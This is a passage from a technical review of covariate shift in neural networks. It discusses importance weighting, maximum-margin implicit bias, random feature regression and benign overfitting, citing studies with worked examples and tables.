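Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, deliberately made networks too small. In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 16 units had to predict a complicated function of 4,096 inputs from 1,024 source examples. With no shift, exact importance weighting did about as well as ordinary training, but its error rose rapidly as the shift grew. In theory the weights lead to the best function for the target, but only with far more data than the experiment had. At the largest shift, the average squared density ratio is e⁹, or about 8,100. By a common rule of thumb, which divides the number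 of examples by this average, the 1,024 examples were equivalent to about an eighth of one example.

Yamamoto and Wainwright propose a different correction, called TILT, that doesn't estimate density ratios. It trains the sum of two functions, f + b, on the labelled source data and penalises b for being large on unlabelled target inputs. After training, it discards b and uses only f. The auxiliary function b can absorb structure that matters only on the source, which frees f to fit the target. With unlimited data and a flexible enough b, this amounts to minimising the squared error of f with each input weighted by

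p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + λ q(x)),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A very small λ gives nearly the target's frequencies, and a very large one gives the source's, apart from a constant factor. In the four-region example with m = 0.3, any λ below 1 leads to the new threshold.

TILT did better than ordinary training with the 16-unit network under larger shifts. It also helped a network of about 14,000 parameters trained on clean CIFAR-100 pictures (small photographs in 100 classes) and tested on darker, blurrier ones. In both experiments, TILT and ordinary training produced networks of the same size. The class therefore contained a better network for the target than ordinary training had found, so terms 3 and 4 together were above zero. The experiments can't separate the two terms. Ordinary training may have missed the source's ideal network because the sample was small, or that network may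 itself have been poor on the target. Yamamoto and Wainwright didn't train the small network on labelled target data, which would have shown how well it could do on the target.

Compression gives less consistent results. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that heavily pruned networks lost more accuracy than unpruned ones on ImageNet-C and on another set of difficult photographs. It also identifies a group of ImageNet photographs on which accuracy is much lower. A harmful shift would have to make these inputs common, though some may just be ambiguous. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), Shen, Edalati and colleagues also found compressed networks less robust than the originals. Of the compressed networks, those with lower-precision weights were the most robust, followed by small networks trained to imitate a large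 one, and then pruned networks.

Other researchers found the opposite. According to *A Winning Hand* (2021), compression can make a network more robust to corrupted pictures if the original has enough parameters to spare. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also found that pruned networks could be more accurate than full ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, depending on the pruning method and the corruption.

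Both findings are consistent with the idea that the ideal classifier moves. Pruning can't reduce term 2, because removing classifiers from a class can't add a better one. But it can reduce the sum of terms 2 and 3. Suppose the threshold model could no longer put its threshold between A and B. Training on the source would then choose the threshold between C and D, and target accuracy at m = 0.3 would be 90% instead of 70%. So a compressed network's accuracy under shift doesn't show whether capacity was the problem. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) measures how much a shift raises each network's loss above its loss on familiar inputs. This is a better measure than plain accuracy, but it still can't separate a moved ideal classifier from the other sources of loss.

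### Strong penalties and frozen features

Strong regularization can make a large network behave like a limited one, as in the simulation with the step function. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that importance weights lose influence on a CIFAR-10 network during training, but that penalizing the network's squared weights restored some of that influence. This fits the idea, but the evidence is thin because test accuracy barely differed between the training conditions in the same project's covariate shift experiments.

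However large the network that produced the features, a linear classifier on frozen features can't represent the label rule exactly unless that rule happens to be linear in them. In Teney and colleagues' experiments on tumour tissue, the last layers that did best on familiar hospitals were not the best on a new one. These results come close to showing that the best last layer changed with the shift, but the shift was not a pure covariate shift, and nobody fitted a last layer to the new hospital's labels for comparison.

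Freezing the features can also turn a covariate shift into a changed label rule if the features leave out something that affects the label, like asbestos exposure in the smoking example. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) rules this out by assuming that the features are sufficient, meaning that they keep what the input reveals about the label. It shows that, under this assumption and a further condition, weights computed from the features give a lower expected target loss than weights computed from the raw inputs once there is enough data. This holds even if the linear classifier is misspecified.

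### Language models with too much to remember

The clearest example of a sudden change in what a real network learns comes from language models. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary web text with short biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained language models on the mixture and asked them to complete sentences about each person.

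Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the training text or less. At 40%, they gave the right answer 80% of the time. Models with 70 million parameters, trained on fewer biographies, recalled almost nothing up to 25% and began to improve steadily only above 30%. When Gu and colleagues fixed the mixture and varied model size, recall stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. They saw similar jumps in a task that required calculating a line's slope.

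Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and does best by spending it where it reduces the average loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the text. Suppose that one more unit of capacity lowers the loss by v on biographies or by u on web text. If

r · v < (1 − r) · u,

the best model spends nothing on biographies. With v = 1 and u = 0.5, the tipping point is r = 1/3. As a model grows, extra capacity helps less and less with web text, so u falls and the tipping point moves to a smaller r.

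This resembles the four-region example. If the input is the preceding text and the label is the next word, changing the share of biographies is nearly a covariate shift, because it changes how often each context occurs but hardly changes which word follows. Training at a 40% share produced a 410-million-parameter model that had memorized most of the biographies, so the class contains such models, but training at a 30% share did not produce one.

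The low-share models may still have failed for another reason, such as very slow learning. Gu and colleagues tested this by training 70-million-parameter models at a 20% share until they had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and recall stayed near zero. At shares where the models did learn, the training steps needed rose at least exponentially as the share fell. Both results are consistent with a shortage of capacity, but neither proves that the best possible model at a 20% share would ignore the biographies. Recalling invented facts is also quite different from classifying a new photograph, where one pattern can apply to thousands of inputs.

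None of these experiments isolates a change in the best classifier a large network can reach. The test proposed in the previous section would come close, by comparing a network trained on both distributions with networks trained on each alone. Researchers would also have to show that the source-trained network's loss on the target persists as the source data grow.

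## Why reweighting the training data barely changes large networks

Importance weighting changes where a limited model makes its mistakes, so it can be used to test whether a network's solution depends on how common each input is. If the network's predictions change when some training examples count a hundred times as much as others, its solution does depend on this. If the predictions stay the same, the network may be one of the rich models for which input frequencies hardly matter.

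Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 pictures of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, with nine random seeds for each. They recorded the share of test pictures that each network labelled "dog".

The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of "dog" answers. The same thing happened with BERT, a language model, when it was fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. However, people normally fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, and with the more extreme weights its answers took over 100 passes to settle. Weights may therefore still matter in networks trained for the usual time.

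L2 regularization, which penalises the network's squared parameters, preserved part of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not. A ResNet also kept some of the effect until Byrd and Lipton removed its batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers.

Removing examples did change the networks. When Byrd and Lipton trained on far fewer images of one class, the networks predicted that class less often, and weighting the examples to compensate for the imbalance did not correct this. The networks therefore depended on which examples were present, but not on how much weight each one had.

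These experiments all assigned weights by class, so they provide only limited evidence about covariate shift. Whether a picture shows a cat or a dog is almost always clear from the picture itself, so a change in the share of dogs is close to a covariate shift, but it is a special case in which all dogs become more common by the same factor. Other covariate shifts require different weights within a class, such as larger weights for dogs photographed at night than for dogs photographed by day.

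### How the weights lose their effect

The theory covers both kinds of weights. It starts with a linear classifier that predicts the label y, either +1 or −1, from the sign of θ·x, and with training data that some such classifier gets entirely right. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = y θ·x, and it is approximately exp(−z) when z is large. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on this loss tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Weighting the examples doesn't change which boundary gradient descent tends towards.

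1. No finite θ minimises the loss. Once every example is on the right side, doubling θ leaves the boundary where it is and lowers every example's loss, so θ keeps growing.
2. Write θ as a length R times a direction u of length 1. The weighted loss is then roughly Σ wᵢ exp(−R mᵢ), where mᵢ = yᵢ u·xᵢ is the margin of example i.
3. The weight can move into the exponent, because wᵢ exp(−R mᵢ) = exp(−R [mᵢ − log(wᵢ)/R]). A weight therefore acts like a reduction of log(wᵢ)/R in the example's margin. For a weight of 256 this is 0.55 when R is 10, and 0.0055 when R is 1,000.
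4. As R grows, the reductions vanish and the examples with the smallest margins make up nearly all of the loss. The best direction is then the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, and it depends only on where the examples lie.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why whole-number weights don't move the boundary that is farthest from its nearest training examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies don't change the distance from any boundary to its nearest example.

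The effect of reweighting fades during training even with only two examples. Suppose a negative example at −1 has weight 1, a positive example at +1 has weight 256, and the classifier's score is ax + c. If the loss is exp(−z), where z is the score times the label (±1), the best c for any given a is ½ log 256, or about 2.8, so the boundary lies at −2.8/a. When a is 2, the boundary is at −1.4 and the classifier calls both examples positive. When a is 5, it is at −0.55, and when a is 50, it is at −0.055, almost midway between the examples. Under gradient descent, a grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the remaining effect of the weights requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

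This also explains why L2 regularization and dropout differ. The L2 penalty stops *a* from growing, so the boundary stays off-centre, whereas dropout doesn't limit *a*. Byrd and Lipton give the same explanation, but they see a practical problem in how the effect of the importance weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to how far the target differs from the source.

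### From linear classifiers to networks

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the weighted case in detail. After t steps, the direction of a linear classifier differs from the maximum-margin direction by at most the order of

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t),

where n is the number of examples, M limits the size of the weights and γ is the largest achievable margin. D is the KL divergence between two sets of shares. One is each example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary, and the other is its share of the total weight. Weights that emphasise the hardest examples make D smaller and can speed up training, but every set of weights leads to the same boundary. If no linear boundary separates the data, the weights have a lasting effect on where it ends up.

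Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result for networks. As the regularization penalty shrinks to zero, a network's smallest margin, adjusted for the size of its parameters, approaches the same maximum however the training examples are weighted. This doesn't show that reweighting leaves the predictions unchanged, because two networks with the same smallest margin can still make different predictions on new inputs.

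Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, let the weights change during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their results therefore also cover methods such as group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group of examples has the highest loss.

For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues start from the fact that each step of gradient descent changes a linear model's parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If no training input is a weighted sum of the others, exactly one such sum, added to the starting parameters, fits all the labels. Every weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore end at the same parameters. They checked this with six pictures of handwritten digits and a model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO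 all reached the same solution.

A sufficiently wide network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training, so the result carries over. A weak penalty doesn't help much either, because if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most the order of √ε. Reweighting matters only if the penalty is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse. With logistic loss, the proof for wide networks needs a penalty from the start, because otherwise the parameters grow until the network no longer resembles a linear model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not behave like these wide networks, and that their results assume very long training.

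### Has the network learned the rule or only the examples?

Reweighting could have little effect for two reasons. The network may have learned the true label rule, which is best under any mix of inputs, or it may merely fit every training example, leaving no mistakes for the reweighting to emphasise. Only the first reason would lead us to expect good accuracy under covariate shift.

A solution can be completely insensitive to the weights and still be badly wrong, as in the earlier regression with ten inputs and five noise-free examples. By Zhai and colleagues' argument, gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution however the five examples are weighted. If the true parameter vector has length 1 and a random direction, that solution has an average squared error of 0.5 on the source. The error rises to 5.45 on a target where one input has 100 times its source variance.

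Byrd and Lipton's networks hadn't learned the true rule either. They misclassified 15% to 20% of the test pictures, although people can nearly always tell a cat from a dog. Networks that differed only in their random seed also disagreed quite often. On an average test picture, 78% of them gave the same answer, whereas networks that had learned the rule would almost never disagree. Agreement across weightings was 82%, but Byrd and Lipton had first taken a majority vote over the nine seeds for each weighting, which removes some of the disagreement.

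They also ran an experiment that comes close to separating the two explanations. They changed 5% of the training labels in each class to the wrong one and trained until the network fitted them all. A picture of a cat then has a 5% chance of being labelled "dog". If dogs count 256 times as much as cats, the weighted odds for that picture are 0.05 × 256 = 12.8 to 0.95 in favour of "dog". The classifier with the lowest weighted error would therefore call every cat a dog, as it would for any weighting above 19:1. But the weights made little difference to the networks' answers. Fitting every example can explain this result, but the true rule can't, because here the best rule changes with the weights.

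Covariate shift can increase the error on the target data even if all weightings lead to the same margin. Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on this error for a network that fits all its training examples. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the average squared density ratio and shrinks as the margin and √n increase, where n is the number of training examples. If the average squared ratio is 4, the network needs four times as many examples to get the same guarantee as without a shift. The actual error may be much lower than the bound.

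### Losses that keep the effect of the weights

The maximum-margin argument depends on how fast the loss falls for examples that the classifier already gets right. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that the argument holds for a large family of losses that fall faster than any inverse power of the margin z, and fails for losses with heavier tails. Wang and colleagues use such a heavier-tailed loss to restore the effect of importance weights. Their loss falls only as 1/z^α for large z, so an example that the classifier gets right by a wide margin still contributes to training.

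In the example with two points, a loss that falls as 1/z leaves the boundary at about −0.73, however long training lasts. The boundary is then 6.3 times as far from one point as from the other, and 6.3 is the cube root of 256. The cube root suggests why Wang and colleagues recommend cubing the usual importance weight in one of their theorems, which concerns two clusters of points, one much rarer in training than in the target. With the cubed weights, the error tends to zero as the amount of data and the number of inputs grow together. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough.

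They then tested the loss on networks trained until they fitted every training example. One task used ten times as many cats as dogs in training and equal numbers in the test. The other was to tell blonde hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Each of the four combinations of hair colour and sex had between 33 and 1,446 training pictures, but the test had equal numbers of each. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Cross-entropy is the usual logistic loss, and the "amplified" weights are the usual weights raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for hair colour.

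| Task and loss | No weights | Usual weights | Amplified weights | Usual weights, training stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 62.5 |
| Cats and dogs, heavy-tailed loss | 56.4 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Hair colour, cross-entropy | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 84.9 |
| Hair colour, heavy-tailed loss | 78.5 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

With cross-entropy and full training, the weights didn't help. With the heavy-tailed loss, amplified weights added 6.6 points on the first task and 4.2 on the second. Stopping early worked about as well or better, and on hair colour it raised accuracy with cross-entropy from 79.3% to 84.9%. Insensitivity to weights therefore comes from the usual loss and long training, and isn't a general property of large networks. The gains are further evidence that these networks hadn't learned the true rule, because weighting could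 improve almost nothing in a network that had.

### Weighting by input instead of class

These two tasks also used weights for whole classes or groups, in shifts that changed the mix of labels. Weights are harder to calculate for covariate shift in images, because the probability of a given photograph is unknown. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a single-author replication of Byrd and Lipton's work, gets around this by merging CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into one class, "animal", and its cars and trucks into another, "vehicle". Changing the ratio of cats to dogs then shifts the inputs within a class by a known amount, so the correct weights are also known.

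Weighting brought no meaningful gain. Test accuracy was about 50.3% for the weighted network, the unweighted one, and a third trained without any shift. Guessing between two classes would give about the same accuracy, so the networks seem to have learned nothing useful for the test, and the result is very weak evidence about whether weighting helps. The replication's explanation for the low accuracy is the variety within each merged class, but telling animals from vehicles should be easier than telling cats from dogs, so a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely.

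Another approach is to compute the weights from a network's learned features. This is circular because the network needs good weights to learn features for the target and good features to estimate the weights. To address this, Fang and colleagues (2020) proposed dynamic importance weighting, which re-estimates the weights as the features change. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* notes that their guarantee for the weights assumes a fixed, invertible transformation of the inputs, which loses no information. Its own method learns the features first, then estimates the weights from them, and then trains a small classifier on top.

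Computing the weights from features is better than computing them from raw inputs because many inputs may shift without affecting the label, and weighting for those shifts only adds noise. The paper works this out for a model in which only one input matters. The source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target density of input j is 1 + τⱼ(2xⱼ − 1). If the weights come from the raw inputs, each irrelevant input multiplies the main part of the excess risk by 1 + τⱼ²/3. Ten irrelevant inputs with τ = 0.9 would make it about 11 times as large. Weighting by raw inputs can therefore work poorly even when the network responds to the weights.

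On six datasets, weights computed from the features raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11.4 points over using the same features without weights. With weights computed from the raw inputs, the change ranged from a 3.3-point loss to a 3.0-point gain. This is the best evidence here that weighting can help a network under covariate shift. It doesn't contradict the maximum-margin argument, because training stopped after 200 passes and, on several datasets, the classes probably overlap too much for a small classifier to separate them. Xu and colleagues found that weights have a lasting effect when the classes can't be separated.

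The largest of these gains came on small or artificial datasets. On Office-Caltech, which has object pictures from four collections, the gain was 2.3 points. The differences between those collections may not be pure covariate shift. The paper also compares its whole method with ordinary training when both start from a network already trained on ImageNet. With three collections as the source and the fourth as the target, ordinary training was 10 to 17 points more accurate on three of the four targets. The two methods differ in more than their weights, so the gap can't be attributed to weighting alone.

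## How extra parameters reduce error under shift, and which shifts undo it

Sanyal and colleagues found that fitting wrong labels can make a network's predictions fragile. But other theorists argue that if a model has far more parameters than it needs to fit the data, each wrong label has little effect on any new prediction, even under a moderate covariate shift. If they are right, extra parameters would help even if a smaller model class already contained the true rule.

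### A network with a frozen first layer

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated the exact error of a simple network under covariate shift. The network has one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights, so it amounts to linear regression on the hidden units' outputs, which are called random features. Training can also include a ridge penalty on the squared output weights.

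The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Tripuraneni and colleagues draw the weights at random, so their results are averages over many possible true rules, unlike the worst-case results of Ma and colleagues. The formulas become exact as the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units grow in fixed proportion. In that limit, the network can learn only linear rules.

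The shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction, where a direction is a weighted combination of input features, such as the overall brightness of a picture. The directions are the eigenvectors of the source's covariance matrix. Let λᵢ be the source variance in direction i, which is the corresponding eigenvalue, and let rᵢ be the target variance there. A direction is strong if λᵢ is large and weak if it is small.

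Tripuraneni and colleagues call one shift easier than another if two things hold. Its total target variance must be no larger, and the ratio

rᵢ under the first shift / rᵢ under the second shift

must never fall as λᵢ rises. A shift is therefore hard, compared with no shift at all, if it moves variance from the strong directions to the weak ones without reducing the total.

Ordinary linear regression shows why this matters. With n examples, d inputs and label noise of variance σ², its expected error on the target, leaving out the noise in the target labels themselves, is

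σ² · d/(n − d − 1) · (average of rᵢ/λᵢ).

Suppose a third of the directions have a source variance of 2 and the rest have 0.5. The total variance is the same in every row of the table.

| Shift | Target variance, strong directions | Target variance, weak directions | Average of rᵢ/λᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Harder | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 |

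The average in the last column is Ge and colleagues' trace divided by the number of inputs. It rises as a shift moves variance into the weak directions.

The same ordering holds for the random feature network if source and target have the same average variance and the labels aren't too noisy. With ReLU hidden units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the noise variance must be at most 0.36 times the variance of the noise-free labels. Above that level, an easier shift can produce a larger error than a harder one. Choosing the best ridge penalty restored the order in the cases Tripuraneni and colleagues tried.

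Many pairs of shifts can't be ranked in this way, because each adds more variance than the other in some weak directions. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with four levels of source variance in which the number of hidden units determines which of two shifts is more harmful.

### What more hidden units buy

The analysis splits the error into bias and variance. Bias is the squared error of the prediction averaged over all possible training sets and random hidden layers. Variance measures how much individual predictions scatter around that average.

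Without a ridge penalty, the variance of the network's predictions becomes very large when it has about as many hidden units as training examples, because it can then only just fit every label and needs huge output weights to do it. Beyond that point, adding hidden units never increases this variance on the source or the target. If the source and target inputs have the same average variance, adding hidden units also never increases the bias, the total error, or the difference in error between a harder and an easier shift.

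For a network with N hidden units and n examples, where N is larger than n, their formula can be rearranged as

error = A + C · n/(N − n).

A and C depend on the shift but not on N. With ReLU units, twice as many examples as inputs, and label noise of variance 0.1, the formula gives A = 0.109 and C = 0.303 on the source in the table above, and A = 0.198 and C = 0.374 under the shift in the table's last row. For comparison, always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

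| Hidden units per example | Source error | Target error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| No limit | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Extra hidden units reduce error under shift, but most of the reduction comes from the first ones added. More than half of the difference between source and target error remains at any width. Reducing A requires more training examples per input.

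The formula also explains why source and target error are exactly linearly related. Both change with N only through n/(N − n), so in this example

target error = 0.064 + 1.23 × source error.

The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones, again assuming equal average variance. This linear relation resembles the trend across real models, but it relates squared errors instead of accuracies. With a ridge penalty, the relation is no longer exactly linear, but it stays close to a line if the penalty is small. It is clearly curved for networks with fewer hidden units than examples.

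A wider network moves along this line, not above it, so extra width adds no effective robustness here, by analogy with Taori and colleagues' definition.

With a ridge penalty and unlimited width, the best penalty is the same for every shift that preserves the average variance, so one can choose it using source data alone. Ma and colleagues found that the best penalty shrinks as the shift grows, but they were minimizing error for the worst possible rule. At moderate widths the choice still matters, because if the penalty is tuned on the source, error under a hard shift can rise over some range as the network gets wider.

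### When the inputs change scale

*Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, the shorter version of the paper, assumes that the average variance stays the same. The longer version drops this assumption and shows cases where a wider network does worse.

Extra width can increase error under shift because a hidden unit may respond differently to large and small inputs. Tripuraneni and colleagues study one activation function, x·exp(−x²), that is nearly linear for small x and approaches zero for large x. If the target's variance is a quarter of the source's, the units' outputs are larger relative to their inputs than they were during training. By the paper's formulas, output weights that recover the right rule on the source then make the average prediction on the target 2.8 times too large. A wider network comes closer to that source solution, so its target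 error can be higher. In their example, tuning the ridge penalty on target data prevented this increase.

ReLU units don't cause this overshoot, because doubling their input doubles their output. Rescaling the inputs to a standard variance, a common practice, also avoids it.

### Fitting noise without much harm

Overfitting is called benign when a model fits every noisy training label exactly but its excess risk still tends to zero as the training data grow. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) studies benign overfitting under covariate shift in linear regression with more input variables than training examples. It uses the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

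Benign overfitting on the source requires a few strong directions and very many weak ones. Mallinar and colleagues call these signal and noise directions, but this report uses "weak" to avoid confusion with noise in the labels. The model can use the weak directions to fit the label noise. Suppose there are D weak directions, each with source variance v.

1. In the weak directions, each training example has a squared length of about Dv, and any two examples are almost at right angles.
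2. Let x be the weak part of one example and ε the noise in its label. To fit that noise, the model can add εx/(Dv) to its weights. This changes its prediction for that example by ε and its predictions for the other examples hardly at all.
3. For a new input x′ with variance v′ in each weak direction, the prediction changes by ε(x·x′)/(Dv). The average square of this change is ε²(v′/v)/D.
4. The n training examples together therefore contribute about n(v′/v)/D times the variance of the label noise.

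With many more weak directions than examples, this contribution is small. Mallinar and colleagues prove a general version for source and target distributions that vary along the same directions. With k strong directions, the variance part of the target error, in multiples of the label noise variance, is

(1/n) · Σ rᵢ/λᵢ + n · Σ rᵢλᵢ / (Σ λᵢ)², up to constant factors.

The first sum runs over the strong directions and the other two over the weak ones. The first term is the usual error from estimating k weights from n examples. The second is the error from the label noise that the model fits using the weak directions.

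The table covers a case with 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions, and weak directions that all have the same source variance. It shows the effect of a shift that multiplies the variance in every weak direction by 50.

| Weak directions | Target variance in them | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | As in the source | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 50 times the source | 0.01 | 0.5 |
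| 1,000,000 | As in the source | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 times the source | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Having ten times as many weak directions makes the model ten times less sensitive to this shift, but it doesn't protect against a shift in the strong directions. If the variance in those directions rose by a factor of 50, the first term would be 0.5 in every row.

Extra weak directions can also add bias that these figures leave out. Together they act like a ridge penalty equal to their total variance, which shrinks the weights in the strong directions. If each strong direction has a variance of 1 and each weak one 0.0001, the shrinkage is about 1% with 100,000 weak directions and 9% with 1,000,000. Mallinar and colleagues report that this bias was negligible in their experiments when the source met the conditions for benign overfitting. Spreading the same total variance over more directions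 also avoids the extra shrinkage.

### Shifts that help

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the excess risk is lower on the target than on the source, and malignant if it is higher. Reducing the variance in every direction is beneficial, and increasing it in every direction is malignant. If the variance changes in opposite ways along the strong and weak directions, the result depends on how many weak directions there are.

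Suppose a shift doubles the variance in the 10 strong directions and halves it in the weak ones, again with 1,000 examples. With 10,000 weak directions, the two terms go from 0.01 + 0.1 to 0.02 + 0.05. Their total falls from 0.11 to 0.07, so the shift is beneficial. With 100,000 weak directions, the total rises from 0.02 to 0.025, so the same shift is malignant, but this second model is still much more accurate on the target. Both labels compare a model's error on the target with its own error on the source, so a beneficial shift is not by itself a reason to prefer a model for the target.

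Experiments on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 tested these predictions. The linear model was fitted to ordinary pictures and tested on blurred and noisy ones. Blurring lowers the variance, and the model was more accurate on blurred pictures than on ordinary ones. Added noise raises the variance in the weak directions and made the model less accurate. Blur and noise together lowered the variance in the strong directions and raised it in the weak ones. As the theory predicts, this combination helped when the model was heavily overparameterized and hurt when it was only mildly so.

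These are fairly demanding tests of the theory, because no linear rule generated the labels and the pictures didn't vary along exactly the same directions after the shift. They also measured accuracy instead of squared error, and a shift that reduces squared error needn't make a classifier more accurate. Halving every input, for example, would cut the excess squared error to a quarter without changing the sign of any prediction, whereas blurring did make this classifier more accurate.

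### When the weak directions stop being weak

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, allow the target to vary along any directions. They find that only the source needs many weak directions. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, the second term would still be about 0.01 if all the target's variance in those directions were in just one of them. Concentrating the variance this way would raise their upper limit on the bias, though, because that limit rises with the largest target variance in any weak direction.

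They also show that ridge regression can perform poorly after a large shift into the weak directions. In their example, the source has a few directions with a variance of 1 and roughly √n directions with a variance of roughly 1/√n, while every direction in the target has a variance of 1. With a ridge penalty of √n, the excess risk on the source falls in proportion to 1/n, but on the target it never falls below a fixed level. No penalty makes the target's excess risk fall faster than 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least about 100 times as many examples.

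Principal component regression does better in this example if the true rule uses only the strong directions. It first finds the directions in which the training inputs vary most, then fits a linear rule to those directions alone. It gives the other directions almost no weight, so extra target variance there does little harm, and ten times as many examples are enough to cut the excess risk to a tenth. But if the label also depends on a weak direction, this method ignores it. (Directions in which the source doesn't vary at all raise further problems.)

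Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a similar failure in random feature networks with ReLU units. Their shift adds a random displacement to each input, which can be about as large as the input itself, and the same rule then assigns a label to the displaced input. The source's excess risk tends to zero as the data grow, but under the worst permitted shift, the target's excess risk stays above a constant times

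τσ² · (p/m + q).

Here τ limits the size of the shift, σ² is the label noise variance, p is the number of inputs, m is the number of hidden units (at least p), and q is the share of the source variance in weak directions.

Widening the network reduces p/m but not q. In both examples that Hao and colleagues use to illustrate their assumptions, q approaches 1 as the data grow, so even unlimited width could at most halve this lower bound. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks reduces the same part of the error that extra width does, so it helps little if the networks are already very wide.

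In their simulations, with 40 training examples and 40 inputs, target error also fell as the networks grew wider. However, the label noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005, so fitted noise probably didn't cause most of that error. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that width helps than they are for this explanation of why.

The proof assumes that the displacement is independent of the input and the training data. An independent displacement is unlikely to align with the combinations of weak directions that the model used to fit label noise. The result therefore doesn't cover shifts that work against the model's weights, as in Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, or adversarial attacks. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which overparameterization made a model more sensitive to such attacks.

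### More parameters or more input dimensions?

In Mallinar and colleagues' linear model, adding a parameter means adding an input. A neural network can have millions of parameters added without changing its inputs, so it isn't obvious whether the theory is about the number of parameters or the number of inputs. Mallinar and colleagues tested this by training three-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs with noisy linear labels until the networks fitted the labels almost exactly.

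When there were more input dimensions than examples, the networks behaved like the linear model. Shifts classed as beneficial in the theory reduced their error relative to the source, and shifts classed as malignant increased it. When there were fewer input dimensions than examples, both kinds of shift increased the error, but the "beneficial" ones increased it less. The number of hidden units didn't change either pattern.

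Ordinary image classification usually belongs to the second case. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and the training set has 50,000 pictures. When Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 until they fitted every example, both blur and noise made them less accurate. So these networks didn't gain from blurring as the linear model did, even though they had far more parameters than training examples.

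This seems to conflict with Tripuraneni and colleagues' result that extra hidden units reduce error. The difference may arise because their hidden units are random, so the layer must be wide to average out the randomness, whereas training can adjust the hidden units of a real network. They leave networks that learn their features for future work. Because their simple model reproduces several patterns seen in deep networks, they suggest that these patterns come from high-dimensional data rather than from anything special about deep learning. That is plausible, but deep networks could produce the same patterns for a different reason.

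Mallinar's and Tang's models are also well-specified, so their results don't cover cases like the four-region example, where the best available classifier changes.

*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) studies one departure from this assumption, using inputs with a single dominant direction and labels that a linear model can't represent exactly. Adding a shift can make overfitting catastrophic, meaning that the error grows without limit. For some shifts, making the dominant direction stronger causes this failure instead of preventing it. Those shifts also change how the label depends on the input, so they aren't pure covariate shifts.

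It's also doubtful that ordinary networks overfit benignly even without a shift. Mallinar and colleagues cite several studies, including earlier work by Mallinar, that found overfitting does lasting harm in many practical settings. The earlier work attributes the harm to the small number of input dimensions. If fitting label noise already raises a network's error on familiar inputs, the theory of benign overfitting can't explain why that network stays accurate on shifted ones.

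## Inputs that vary in ways the training data never did

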